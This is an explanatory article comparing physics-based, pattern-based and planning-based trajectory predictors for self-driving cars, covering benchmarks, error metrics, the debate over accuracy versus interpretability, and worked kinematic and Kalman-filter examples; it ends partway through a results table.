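# Accuracy and interpretability in trajectory prediction for self-driving cars: physics-based, pattern-based and planning-based models compared

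## What a prediction module does and three ways to build one

Trajectory prediction, also called motion prediction or motion forecasting, means forecasting where other road users will be over the next few seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so software that reacts only to where a cyclist is now will often react too late. Merging and turning across oncoming traffic are also hard to plan without guessing what others will do. Engineers have built predictors from equations of motion, patterns in recorded traffic and assumptions about what drivers want. These methods differ in accuracy and in how easily a person can understand how the input led to the forecast.

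### Between perception and planner

Most self-driving software is a chain of modules. *A Generic Framework for Motion Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Karle, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, describes the usual order. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into lists of detected objects, a map of the surroundings and an estimate of the car's own state. Tracking links the detections from one frame to the next to give each road user an identity and a history. The prediction module uses these histories to estimate how each road user will move. The planner uses the estimates to choose the car's path and speed, and a control module carries out the plan.

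Not every company divides the work this way. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Waymo's modular structure with Tesla's predictor, which it describes as an end-to-end network that works from camera images.

In the modular design, the main input is a tracked history of positions, usually with speed and heading, often sampled ten times per second. Physics-based models typically need only the last step or two, while deep neural networks can use much longer histories. Many modules also receive a high-definition map with lane centres, lane boundaries, crosswalks and stop signs, and some receive the state of the traffic lights. To use the map, the car must know its own position precisely, and somebody must keep the map up to date.

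A prediction module's output is most often a trajectory, which is a sequence of timed positions. It can also take other forms, such as a manoeuvre label ("turn right") or a grid with the probability that something will occupy each cell. One trajectory per road user is rarely enough, because the same past can lead to different futures. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a junction in a lane marked for both straight on and left. A model limited to one answer and trained to minimise squared distance would do best by predicting a path between the two, which no driver would take. Current models avoid this by producing several distinct futures, or modes, each with a probability. They typically produce six, according to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026).

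### Three forecasts for one highway scene

Karle introduces the three classes of predictor with a drawing of a two-lane highway. Car 1 is following a slower car, car 2, in the same lane. Car 1 has just begun to turn, while car 2 is driving straight. The task is to predict where car 1 will go.

A physics-based model runs explicit equations of motion forward from the current state. If it holds speed and turning rate constant, it predicts that car 1 will follow a circular arc off the road. For example, at 30 m/s and a turning rate of 0.02 radians per second, the predicted path drifts 0.3 m sideways in the first second, 1.2 m in two seconds and 7.5 m in five, or roughly two lane widths. The forecast is reasonable for a second or two but then becomes implausible, because an observer would expect the driver to straighten up.

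A pattern-based model learns from recorded traffic how motion usually continues. Here it uses the states of both cars, the distance between them and the shape of the road. This situation most closely matches the overtaking pattern it has learned, so it forecasts that car 1 will overtake.

A planning-based model assumes that car 1 pursues a goal at low cost, and compares the costs of its possible manoeuvres. The cost might include lost time, hard braking and closeness to other cars. In Karle's example, car 1 can either change lanes and accelerate along the fast lane, at cost θ₁, or overtake and move back to the right lane, at cost θ₂. In the drawing θ₁ is smaller, so the model predicts that car 1 will change lanes and stay in the fast lane.

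The scene illustrates that physics-based models rely on mechanics, pattern-based models on data, and planning-based models on assumed goals. Because it is only an illustration, it can't show which class is the most accurate. It also slightly understates what physics-based models can do, since a designer can give them a map as well.

The taxonomy comes from *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019), a survey that covers pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars. It summarizes each class as a sequence of steps. Physics-based prediction ("sense – predict") measures the state and then runs the equations of motion. Pattern-based prediction ("sense – learn – predict") adds a step that extracts patterns from data. Planning-based prediction ("sense – reason – predict") instead adds a step that works out likely goals and ways of reaching them.

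Five years earlier, Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier (2014), in *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles*, had divided models into physics-based, manoeuvre-based and interaction-aware. Those categories mix how a model works with how much of the scene it takes into account. Rudenko and colleagues treat modelling approach and contextual cues as separate dimensions, so a physics-based model may ignore its surroundings or account for road geometry and other road users. This separation matters when comparing accuracy with interpretability, because adding a map to equations of motion need not make them unreadable, and a deep network is still hard to follow when its only input is one car's history.

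In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), Wang, Lavoie and colleagues keep the physics-based and planning-based classes but replace the pattern-based class with deep learning, because deep networks now dominate the benchmarks. They add that many models combine methods from more than one class.

### The benchmarks

Researchers compare predictors on shared recordings of traffic. The model receives the first part of a recording and forecasts the rest, and its score depends on how close the forecast is to the actual movement. Three benchmarks appear often in the literature. ETH/UCY combines two small collections of pedestrians filmed from above, from ETH Zurich and the University of Cyprus, which researchers usually treat as one. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger collection from the test fleet of the company Argo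 AI. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from Google's sister company Waymo.

| | ETH/UCY | Argoverse 2 | Waymo Open Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road users to forecast | pedestrians | vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians | vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians |
| History given | 3.2 s (by custom) | 5 s | 1 s |
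| Horizon | 4.8 s (by custom) | 6 s | 8 s |
| Size | five scenes | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s | about 104,000 segments of 20 s |
| Location | Switzerland, Cyprus | six US cities | six US cities |

Both driving datasets deliberately favor difficult situations. Ettinger and colleagues note that most vehicles in ordinary traffic drive straight at constant speed, so they searched a far larger archive for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters. Wilson and colleagues scored each recorded track for interest and kept the high scorers. This selection greatly increases the error of simple predictors. On the first Argoverse dataset, a model that assumes constant velocity ended 7.89 m from the truth on average, slightly better than a method that looked up similar past trajectories with the help of a map (8.12 m). On Argoverse 2, the constant-velocity error is 17.44 m. Part of the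 increase comes from the prediction horizon, which doubled from three seconds to six, but the constant-velocity model also did worse than the lookup method this time. Physics-based models therefore look worse on these benchmarks than they would in ordinary driving.

The histories are also cleaner than those a car has on the road. Ettinger and colleagues produced Waymo's tracks with an offline system that has ample computing power and uses later frames to correct earlier ones, which a car can't do while driving. Wang and colleagues list the assumption of noise-free input as one of the main reasons benchmark results carry over poorly to real vehicles.

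### Measuring the error

The basic scores are displacement errors, distances in metres between predicted and actual positions. Let yₜ be the actual position at time step t, ŷₜ the predicted one, and T the last step. The average displacement error is

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

and the final displacement error, FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖, counts the end point alone. For a model that gives k trajectories, minADE and minFDE are the errors of the best one.

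The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the k predicted trajectories ends close enough to their actual position. Argoverse 2 sets the limit at 2 m. The Waymo benchmark allows more error along the direction of travel than across it, and more for fast road users than for slow ones. At eight seconds, a prediction may be off by up to 6 m lengthwise and 3 m sideways for a road user that started at more than 11 m/s, and by half as much for one that started below 1.4 m/s.

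None of these scores depends on the probabilities that the model attached to its trajectories. Brier-minFDE, by which Wilson and colleagues order the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, adds a penalty for them:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the trajectory that came closest. Suppose a model predicts three modes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and they end 6 m, 1 m and 9 m from the truth. Then minFDE is 1 m, and the case does not count as a miss. Yet the mode that the model rated likeliest is 6 m off, perhaps in another lane. Brier-minFDE is 1 + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.64 m. Had the good mode carried the probability of 0.7, the score would have been 1.09 m. The penalty can never exceed 1, so even a model that gave the right future no chance at all would lose only a single metre.

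The same gap appears in real results. BANet, the winner of the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge, had a minFDE of 1.36 m with six trajectories and 4.61 m with only one. Its Brier-minFDE was 1.92 m, so the average penalty was 0.56. If every case were alike, the model would have assigned a probability of about one quarter to the trajectory that proved best. A planner does not know in advance which of the six to trust, so the 1.36 m figure overstates the model's accuracy in use.

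Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE keeps improving as a model makes more guesses, even if its probabilities are poor. They proposed mean average precision (mAP) instead. mAP sorts guesses by confidence, counts a guess as correct if it falls within the miss-rate thresholds, and measures how many correct ones come near the top of the list. It is calculated separately for eight shapes of trajectory, such as left turns and U-turns, then averaged, so that rare manoeuvres count as much as driving straight. In their test, mAP stopped improving at three guesses for horizons of three and five seconds, and at six guesses for eight seconds. According to Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page, the current leaderboard uses a variant called soft mAP, which does not penalise a model for placing several trajectories near the truth.

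Improving a model's score on one metric can worsen its score on another. Knoche and colleagues explain that a model lowers its minFDE by bunching its six trajectories around the most likely future, but raises its mAP by spreading them out. Some research groups train separate models for separate metrics. A model's ranking therefore depends partly on how well it forecasts and partly on how well its designers fitted it to the metric. None of these metrics measures how well a car would drive using the forecasts.

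### How much of the scene a model takes in

Ettinger and colleagues measured how much context improves prediction by training a family of recurrent neural networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) on the Waymo data with different inputs. For vehicles at eight seconds, minADE was 2.63 m when the network received only the road user's own history. Adding the map alone reduced it to 1.54 m, and adding only a component for interactions between road users reduced it to 1.67 m. With both it was 1.36 m, and traffic lights reduced it by a further 0.02 m. The map and the other road users evidently provide some of the same information. For pedestrians, the full set of inputs reduced minADE by less, from 0.73 m to 0.63 m.

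These networks forecast each road user separately, even when their input includes the others. Joint prediction forecasts all road users together. Suppose cars A and B approach a merge, and each may go first or give way. Separate prediction gives each car two trajectories, each with a probability of one half, which makes four pairs. The cars collide in one pair and wait for each other in another, but the output doesn't mark these pairs as less likely than the two sensible ones. A joint model would predict two futures for the whole scene, one with car A ahead and one with car B ahead. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of road users, and eight road users with six trajectories each already give 6⁸, or about 1.7 million.

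Joint scoring is stricter than scoring each road user separately on its own best trajectory. It uses the predicted future with the smallest error summed over all road users, so a model cannot be scored on car A's trajectory from one future and car B's from another. Waymo's interactive test set uses joint scoring for pairs of road users whose paths affect each other.

Ettinger and colleagues compared separate and joint training on such pairs, using a basic network without map, traffic lights or the interaction component. At three seconds, both gave a minADE of 0.65 m for vehicles. Joint training gave a slightly lower minADE at five seconds, 1.59 m against 1.66 m, and a lower one at eight, 3.81 m against 4.16 m. Its mAP was better at three and eight seconds but slightly worse at five. They call the experiment preliminary, and the gain is modest, but as one would expect, it appears at horizons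 long enough for one driver to respond to another.

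## The argument that modelling the whole scene costs interpretability

A model that takes in the map, the traffic signals and the other road users usually predicts vehicles' movements better than one that tracks only a single car, but it is usually harder to understand. Karle, Geisslinger and colleagues (2022) concluded in their review, *Scenario Understanding and Motion Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, that there is a trade-off between explainability and holism, meaning how much of the scene a model takes into account. If they are right, engineers may have to choose between forecasts that are good enough for driving and forecasts that a safety assessor can check.

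### The evidence for the trade-off

The review sorts predictors into physics-based, pattern-based and planning-based classes, then compares one method from each on what it can do and what it takes to use it in a car. Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand (2024), in *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction*, note that the review included explainability in the comparison and generalised from the example methods to whole classes. The trade-off is therefore a judgement drawn from three examples, which differ in more than their explainability. Okanovic and colleagues also suspect that a class is too broad a unit of comparison, because a designer can make parts of a model explainable through its data, architecture or training objective.

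Karle restated the trade-off two years later in his dissertation, contrasting deterministic physics-based models with complex models, mostly deep networks. The physics-based models suit safety tasks such as checking a planned path during the drive, but they either make very cautious forecasts or miss changes of manoeuvre. The complex models can describe such changes if the training data are good enough.

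Much of his criticism of deep networks, though, concerns robustness rather than readability. He cites a test in which the average displacement error of two learned predictors rose by up to 78% on road types, countries and speeds that differed from those in their training data. But a model with ten readable parameters, fitted to traffic in one city, could also fail in another. Some of the errors that seem to come from a model's opacity actually come from learning from limited data.

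Rudenko and colleagues had already weighed the three classes against each other in 2019:

| Class | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | fast; needs little or no training data; works in many environments | short horizons; few obstacles; lacks the "greater picture" |
| Pattern-based | copes with complex, unknown dynamics and fairly long horizons | needs much data from the same type of place; may fail if the layout changes |
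| Planning-based | better long-term forecasts than physics-based models; adapts to new places better than pattern-based ones | needs a map and explicit goals; computing time can grow exponentially with the number of road users |

They list interpretability among the reasons engineers like physics-based models for collision avoidance. But they also point out that too few studies had compared the accuracy of the classes of model. Their conclusion rests more on how each class works than on direct comparisons of performance.

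### Scene coverage, accuracy and size

The models that top the benchmarks tend to be large and accurate and to model the whole scene, but a model can have any one of these properties without the others.

A model can account for the whole scene and still be small enough for its equations to fit on one page. In a social-force model, for example, a goal attracts each pedestrian, neighbours and walls repel them, and a few parameters set the strength of these forces.

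A model can also be accurate with almost no information about its surroundings. In a blog post on trajectory forecasting, the Stanford AI Lab notes that simple equations of motion sometimes beat state-of-the-art methods at predicting pedestrians. A map doesn't guarantee accuracy, since on the first Argoverse dataset the lookup method that used one did slightly worse than assuming constant velocity. A network with millions of weights may take only one car's past positions as input.

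Ettinger and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of scene coverage by varying the inputs to one family of networks, but the new inputs also brought new components with more weights. A cleaner test would give a readable model and an unreadable one the same inputs and training data, then compare their errors. Another useful test would add inputs to a readable model step by step until people can no longer follow it.

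### Four meanings of interpretability

People who call a predictor interpretable may mean any of four things:

- They can follow the mechanism, step by step, from input to forecast.
- They can read the output, for example a named manoeuvre.
- A separate method can explain a forecast after the fact.
- They can prove something about the output, for example that a predicted path never leaves the road.

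Okanovic and colleagues cite ISO 22989, an international standard that defines explainability as the property of expressing the factors behind a decision in a way that humans can understand. A readable mechanism and a good after-the-fact explanation could both meet this definition.

A linear regression could forecast a car's position from the last five seconds of history for 20 road users. With ten samples per second and four numbers per sample for each road user, it would have 4,000 inputs, and so 4,000 weights for each predicted coordinate. It would only multiply and add, so anyone could check each step, but nobody could keep 4,000 weights in mind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) says people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

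Single weights mean little here either. A car's speed barely changes from one step to the next, so the fit may give one step a large positive weight and its neighbour a large negative one. Proofs, on the other hand, are easy. If each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the largest possible forecast is

b + Σᵢ max(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

where wᵢ are the weights and b is a constant.

A reachable set contains all positions that a road user could occupy at a given time within stated physical limits. If a car can accelerate by at most 8 m/s² in any direction, then after two seconds it must be within ½ · 8 · 2² = 16 m of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. This calculation is fully transparent, and its result is certain as long as the limit holds. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) develops such predictions to guarantee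 the safety of self-driving cars. But the resulting circle is 32 m across, about nine lanes wide, and it doesn't show which lane the car will take, which is what the planner most needs to know.

If a network outputs the label "will yield", an engineer can compare the label with what happened, but can't tell from it whether the network responded to the other car's braking or to an irrelevant detail of the map. Okanovic and colleagues warn that readable inputs and outputs can mask a black box. If the network produces its label and its trajectory separately, the two may disagree.

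After-the-fact explanations, such as highlighting the road users that most affected the label, might fill the gap, but Rudin argues that they cannot be fully faithful, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model redundant. She shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for a husky and the other for a flute, and they look essentially the same. Highlighting a cyclist would likewise show that the cyclist affected the label, but not whether the cyclist made yielding more or less likely.

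Finally, a planning-based model can predict that a car will take its lowest-cost option but compute the costs with a deep network. An engineer can see that the model predicts the car will pull out because pulling out has a cost of 3.1 and waiting has a cost of 4.7, but the reasons for those costs are as obscure as in any other deep network. With a hand-written cost function of four terms, the engineer could trace the difference to, say, lost time. Both models are planning-based, so a model's class doesn't determine how interpretable it is.

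### The argument in four premises

The trade-off matters for self-driving cars because of a longer argument, parts of which different authors defend:

1. Accurate prediction several seconds ahead needs the whole scene.
2. The dependencies within a scene are too many to write by hand, so large models must learn them from data.
3. Nobody can inspect such models as they can inspect equations.
4. Safety approval needs inspection.

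If all four are true, developers can have accurate long-range prediction only at the price of approval.

There is good evidence that predicting vehicles' motion several seconds ahead needs the whole scene. Context roughly halved the error of Ettinger and colleagues' networks at eight seconds. *MixNet* (Karle, Török and colleagues, 2022), which presents a predictor for racing cars, puts the useful range of physics-based models at about two seconds, because drivers do not hold their speed and steering constant for longer. Context helped much less for pedestrians.

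Some tasks also need only a short horizon. Braking from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 1.7 seconds, and Rudenko and colleagues already considered basic emergency braking a solved use of prediction in 2019. Merging requires predicting further ahead. The premise would be false if a model given only one car's history predicted as accurately as scene-wide models five to eight seconds ahead, in situations where drivers react to each other.

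The claim that large models must learn these dependencies is less certain. Janjoš (2024), in a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argues that hand-engineered solutions don't scale to long horizons and rich environments. According to Wang and colleagues, such solutions would have to cover goals, social norms, interactions, the layout of the surroundings and the law. *MixNet* adds that writing a comprehensive cost function by hand takes specialist knowledge, and that complex traffic is hard to represent in one.

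A model can cover many dependencies with few rules. Twenty road users form 380 ordered pairs in which one might influence the other, but a single car-following formula, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, can cover every pair in which one car follows another. A learned model can also be small, since an algorithm can fit the weights of a cost function with ten readable terms. To refute the premise that accurate whole-scene prediction needs a large model, someone would have to show that a compact model, hand-written or learned, predicts as accurately as a large network given the same inputs and data.

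Engineers can inspect some large learned models in the sense of proving a property of the output, even though they cannot follow the mechanism of an ordinary deep network. In MixNet, the network predicts the car's speed and acceleration, but it can form a path only by blending four curves that run along the racetrack, including its two edges and its centre line. The predicted path therefore stays on the track even when the forecast is wrong. Showing that people can follow a large network would require stronger evidence, such as engineers studying one and then correctly predicting how its forecasts change in new scenes, for example after somebody removes a cyclist.

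*Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen, 2025) says that the black-box nature of learned predictors makes approval and public trust harder to gain. *MixNet* goes further, saying that nobody can properly supervise the behaviour of such methods without explainability. These difficulties do not make approval impossible, however. Karle cites an EU type-approval regulation with a criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, which concerns outcomes rather than how the software works. The premise would be false if an authority approved a driverless car based on tests and monitoring, without inspecting its predictor.

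The argument also holds only if "inspection" means the same thing throughout. If approval requires only proof that a network's forecasts stay within certain limits, a large network with built-in limits could gain approval even if nobody understands how it works, and the conclusion would not follow.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She criticises a chart from a 2016 announcement by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows explainability falling as accuracy rises. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Comparisons between kinematic models and current networks raise a similar question, especially when the kinematic model receives one car's state and the network receives the whole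 scene.

Rudin's main evidence comes from tables of data. In Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that draws on more than 130 factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring challenge, the company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models performed just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions that the team could correct.

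Rudin gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in other fields too. A finite dataset often permits many models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. That is a good reason to search for one, but she presents the idea as a theory still to be confirmed.

The simplest interpretable models are clearly much less accurate in difficult traffic situations. On Argoverse 2, when each model predicts a single trajectory, a constant-velocity forecast ends almost four times as far from the true final position as BANet's. An interpretable model that also used information about the map and other road users would be a fairer comparison.

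One reply to Rudin is that traffic scenes fit poorly into the fixed columns of a table, because the number of road users varies, they have no natural order, and their relations change from moment to moment. Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features, and the fields in which she reports never having needed a black box are healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

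This reply is only partly convincing. A prediction module usually receives tracked positions, speeds and lane boundaries, which people already understand, so its input is closer to Rudin's tables than a photograph is. Even for photographs, she describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with learned examples, such as the typical head of a species. So far, these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues derived them from.

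Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If the same is true of trajectory prediction, the scarcity of interpretable models at the top of the leaderboards is only weak evidence that they can't be accurate.

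### Learned predictors in driverless cars

In 2019, Rudenko and colleagues observed that developers tended to use pattern-based methods in applications that were not safety-critical, "where explainability is less of an issue". These methods are now used in safety-critical applications too. Waymo's driverless taxis rely on learned prediction, and Tesla's predictor, according to Abdel Madjid and colleagues, keeps learning from data collected by the company's cars around the world.

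So learned predictors have reached the road without readable equations. This weakens the premise that safety approval needs inspection, but doesn't refute it, because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. A driverless taxi on a US street therefore doesn't mean that a federal authority has approved its prediction software.

Learned predictors may not work alone in these cars either. A company could use a network to plan several seconds ahead and equations of motion to check for imminent collisions, which would fit what Rudenko and colleagues wrote about the uses of physics-based models. Karle noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the top-ranked competition models in a complete driving system. Companies publish little about the models in their cars, so outsiders can't tell how closely those models resemble the leaderboard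 networks.

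## Physics-based prediction with equations of motion and reachable sets

Physics-based models suit short-range collision checks because an engineer can trace each forecast back to a few measured numbers. Most are kinematic models, which link position, speed, heading and turning rate but leave out forces. Karle explains that a car's sensors cannot measure the data needed to model another vehicle's tyres and engine, and that prediction doesn't require so much detail. Including forces sometimes improves forecasts, though. Rudenko and colleagues cite a model of cyclists that includes driving force, slope, rolling resistance and air resistance, and that was more accurate than a constant-velocity model for forecasts up to 2.5 seconds ahead.

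### Three kinematic models

Consider a road user at position (x₀, y₀) with speed v and heading ψ, the angle between its direction of travel and the x-axis. The constant-velocity model assumes that speed and heading stay the same:

x(t) = x₀ + vt · cos ψ

y(t) = y₀ + vt · sin ψ

The constant-acceleration model keeps the heading but lets the speed change at a steady rate a. The distance travelled is then

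s(t) = vt + ½at²

The constant-acceleration formula works while a car is speeding up or slowing down, but it keeps applying the deceleration after the car has stopped. A car that brakes from 15 m/s at 3 m/s² stops after 5 seconds and 37.5 m. The formula then predicts that the car reverses, and puts it back at 24 m 8 seconds after braking began. A designer has to add a rule that braking ends when the car stops.

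The constant-turn-rate model keeps the speed and lets the heading change by ω radians per second, which produces a circle of radius v/ω:

x(t) = x₀ + (v/ω) · [sin(ψ + ωt) − sin ψ]

y(t) = y₀ + (v/ω) · [cos ψ − cos(ψ + ωt)]

Karle cites a comparison in which a model with constant turning rate and constant acceleration gave the best compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation, although it was sensitive to noise. He also points out that models of this type treat speed v and turning rate ω as independent, so they can predict that a parked car will spin on the spot if its turning rate is noisy. Holding the curvature ω/v constant avoids this.

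The kinematic bicycle model, which treats each axle's two wheels as one, avoids it too. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) uses it as ω = (v/L) · tan δ, where ω is the turning rate, v the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. For a car with L = 2.8 m at 15 m/s, a steering angle of just over one degree gives a turning rate of 0.1 radians per second. A small error in the estimated steering angle therefore grows into a large error in the forecast.

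### A lane change in numbers

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s on a two-lane road moves 3.5 m to the left, into the next lane. Its driver turns left at 0.1 radians per second for about 1.5 seconds, turns right at the same rate for another 1.5 seconds, and then drives straight on. The predictor receives the car's state at the start, when the car is still parallel to the road but already turning.

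| Time | Actual sideways movement | Turning model | Constant velocity | Error of turning model | Error of constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 1.7 m | 1.7 m | 0 m | 0 m | 1.7 m |
| 3 s | 3.5 m | 6.7 m | 0 m | 3.2 m | 3.5 m |
| 6 s | 3.5 m | 26.2 m | 0 m | 23 m | 3.5 m |

The turning model is exactly right until the driver steers back. By 3 seconds it is barely more accurate than the simpler model, and by 6 seconds its predicted position is far off the road. The simpler model's error stays at 3.5 m because it misses only the lane change.

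The equation explains the 23 m error. For small angles, the sideways movement is about ½vωt², so doubling the horizon quadruples it. The formula doesn't include the lane, so it can't predict that the driver will straighten up. An engineer can quickly find the cause of the error, but has to look outside the equation to fix it.

One remedy is to give the predictor a map. Rudenko and colleagues describe a predictor that treats the centre lines of lanes as extra measurements, which pull the predicted path back towards a lane. At a junction, it starts a separate forecast for each lane the car might take. Another predictor forecasts pedestrians' movement along a network of pavements and crossings, and its designers tested it up to 10 seconds ahead. An engineer can still follow each step of both methods.

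### Kalman filters and growing uncertainty

The table assumes perfect measurements, but measured positions are noisy. Software has to infer turning rate and acceleration from them, which makes those values noisier still. The Kalman filter deals with this by combining a motion model with the measurements and giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. It stores an estimate x̂ of the road user's state, such as position and velocity, and a matrix P that describes how large the errors in this estimate may be and how they are related.

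In the predict step, the filter moves the estimate forward by one time step:

x̂⁻ = F x̂

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F is the motion model written as a matrix. For constant velocity, it adds speed times elapsed time to the position. Q adds uncertainty for everything that the model leaves out, such as braking. When a measurement z arrives, the update step corrects the estimate:

K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (z − H x̂⁻)

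P = (I − K H) P⁻

H selects the quantities that the sensor measures, R describes the sensor's noise, and I is the identity matrix. The gain K determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. Suppose the model predicts that a car is at 45 m, with a variance of 1 m², and the sensor measures its position as 46 m, with a variance of 0.25 m². The gain is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 45.8 m, and its variance falls to 0.2 m².

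To forecast several seconds ahead, the filter repeats the predict step without any updates, so the uncertainty keeps growing. For a car moving along a line, with independent errors in position and speed, the variance of its position after t seconds is

σₚ² + σᵥ²t² + qt³/3

where σₚ and σᵥ are the initial standard deviations of position and speed, and q is the strength of random changes in acceleration. With σₚ = 0.2 m, σᵥ = 0.5 m/s and q = 1 m²/s³, the standard deviation is 0.8 m after one second, 3.4 m after three and 9.0 m after six. At six seconds the last term supplies almost nine tenths of the variance. Better sensors would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty concerns what the driver will do.

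These formulas are exact only for linear models, such as constant velocity and constant acceleration, with normally distributed errors. For the turning model, engineers use approximations such as the extended Kalman filter, which replaces the curve with its tangent at each step, or the unscented Kalman filter, which runs a few carefully chosen points through the equations. Both filters produce a probability distribution centred on one path. In the lane-change example, the centre of that distribution is still off the road after six seconds.

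### Several motion models at once

The interacting multiple model runs several filters in parallel, perhaps one for driving straight and one for turning. Before each step, it mixes their estimates to give every filter a sensible starting point. Each filter then predicts and updates as usual, and the weight of model j becomes proportional to

Λⱼ · Σᵢ pᵢⱼ μᵢ

Here μᵢ is the previous weight of model i, pᵢⱼ is the probability that the road user switches from motion i to motion j, and Λⱼ measures how well model j predicted the latest measurement. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the models' forecasts.

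Suppose a predictor starts with a weight of 0.9 on the model for driving straight and 0.1 on the model for turning, with a 5% chance of a switch at each step. The driver begins to turn, and each new measurement fits the turning model five times as well as the straight one. The weight on turning rises to 0.45 after one measurement and 0.81 after two. At ten measurements per second, the predictor detects the turn within 0.2 seconds.

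However, it can detect only changes that have already begun. It will switch back once the driver straightens up, but it can't predict that moment from the car's motion alone. Rudenko and colleagues describe pedestrian predictors that use hand-written rules to anticipate such changes. One switches between walking and stopping according to the pedestrian's head orientation, the distance to the kerb and how critical the situation is. A predictor for cyclists considers five options (straight on, and turns of 45 or 90 degrees to either side) and assigns zero probability to those that don't fit the road layout. These rules are easy to read, but someone has to think of each one in advance.

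### Two hand-written rules for interaction

The models so far treat each road user separately. The physicists Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár proposed the social force model for pedestrians in 1995. In a common form, a pedestrian with velocity **v** accelerates by

d**v**/dt = (v₀**e** − **v**)/τ + Σⱼ A · exp(−dⱼ/B) · **n**ⱼ

The first term accelerates the pedestrian towards the desired speed v₀ in the direction **e** of the goal, over a time τ. The sum adds a push away from each neighbour or wall j, along the direction **n**ⱼ. This push weakens as the gap dⱼ grows, and A and B set its strength and range. With A = 2 m/s² and B = 0.3 m, a neighbour 0.6 m away causes an acceleration of 0.27 m/s², and one 0.3 m away causes 0.74 m/s².

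For cars in a single lane, Martin Treiber and colleagues published the Intelligent Driver Model in 2000. It gives the acceleration of a car with speed v and a gap s to the car ahead:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The driver wants to travel at speed v₀ and keep a gap of s\*. This gap is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in the time headway T, and an extra distance that depends on Δv, the speed at which the driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead. The constants a and b are the driver's usual acceleration and comfortable braking rate.

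With v₀ = 20 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s and a = b = 1.5 m/s², a driver travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind a car at the same speed, has a desired gap of 24.5 m and keeps an almost constant speed. If the car ahead travels at 10 m/s instead, the desired gap rises to 49.5 m and the driver brakes at 3.1 m/s². The whole difference comes from the Δv term, so an engineer can say exactly why the model predicts braking.

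Designers can also fit such rules to individual drivers. Rudenko and colleagues cite a predictor that estimates the constants of the Intelligent Driver Model from radar observations of the car ahead, then forecasts that car's speed and position up to 10 seconds ahead. This is some evidence that smaller models can also learn the dependencies in a scene. But the Intelligent Driver Model covers just one of them, and does not describe who goes first at a merge or what a driver does when a pedestrian steps onto the road.

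### Constant velocity against neural networks

Simple physics-based models can perform well. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) compared a constant-velocity model with neural networks on the ETH/UCY recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. Each model could use eight positions (3.2 seconds of movement) to forecast the next twelve (4.8 seconds). The networks were trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth, with each scene held out in turn. The constant-velocity model needed no training. It took the pedestrian's movement between the last two observed positions and repeated it twelve times.

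RED and SR-LSTM were leading networks of the time that gave one forecast. Social GAN gave 20, of which only the best counted. For a fair comparison with it, Schöller and colleagues also produced 20 constant-velocity forecasts by adding random angles, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, to the direction of walking. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres:

| Scene | Constant velocity | RED | SR-LSTM | Constant velocity, best of 20 | Social GAN, best of 20 |
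|---|---|---|---|---|---|
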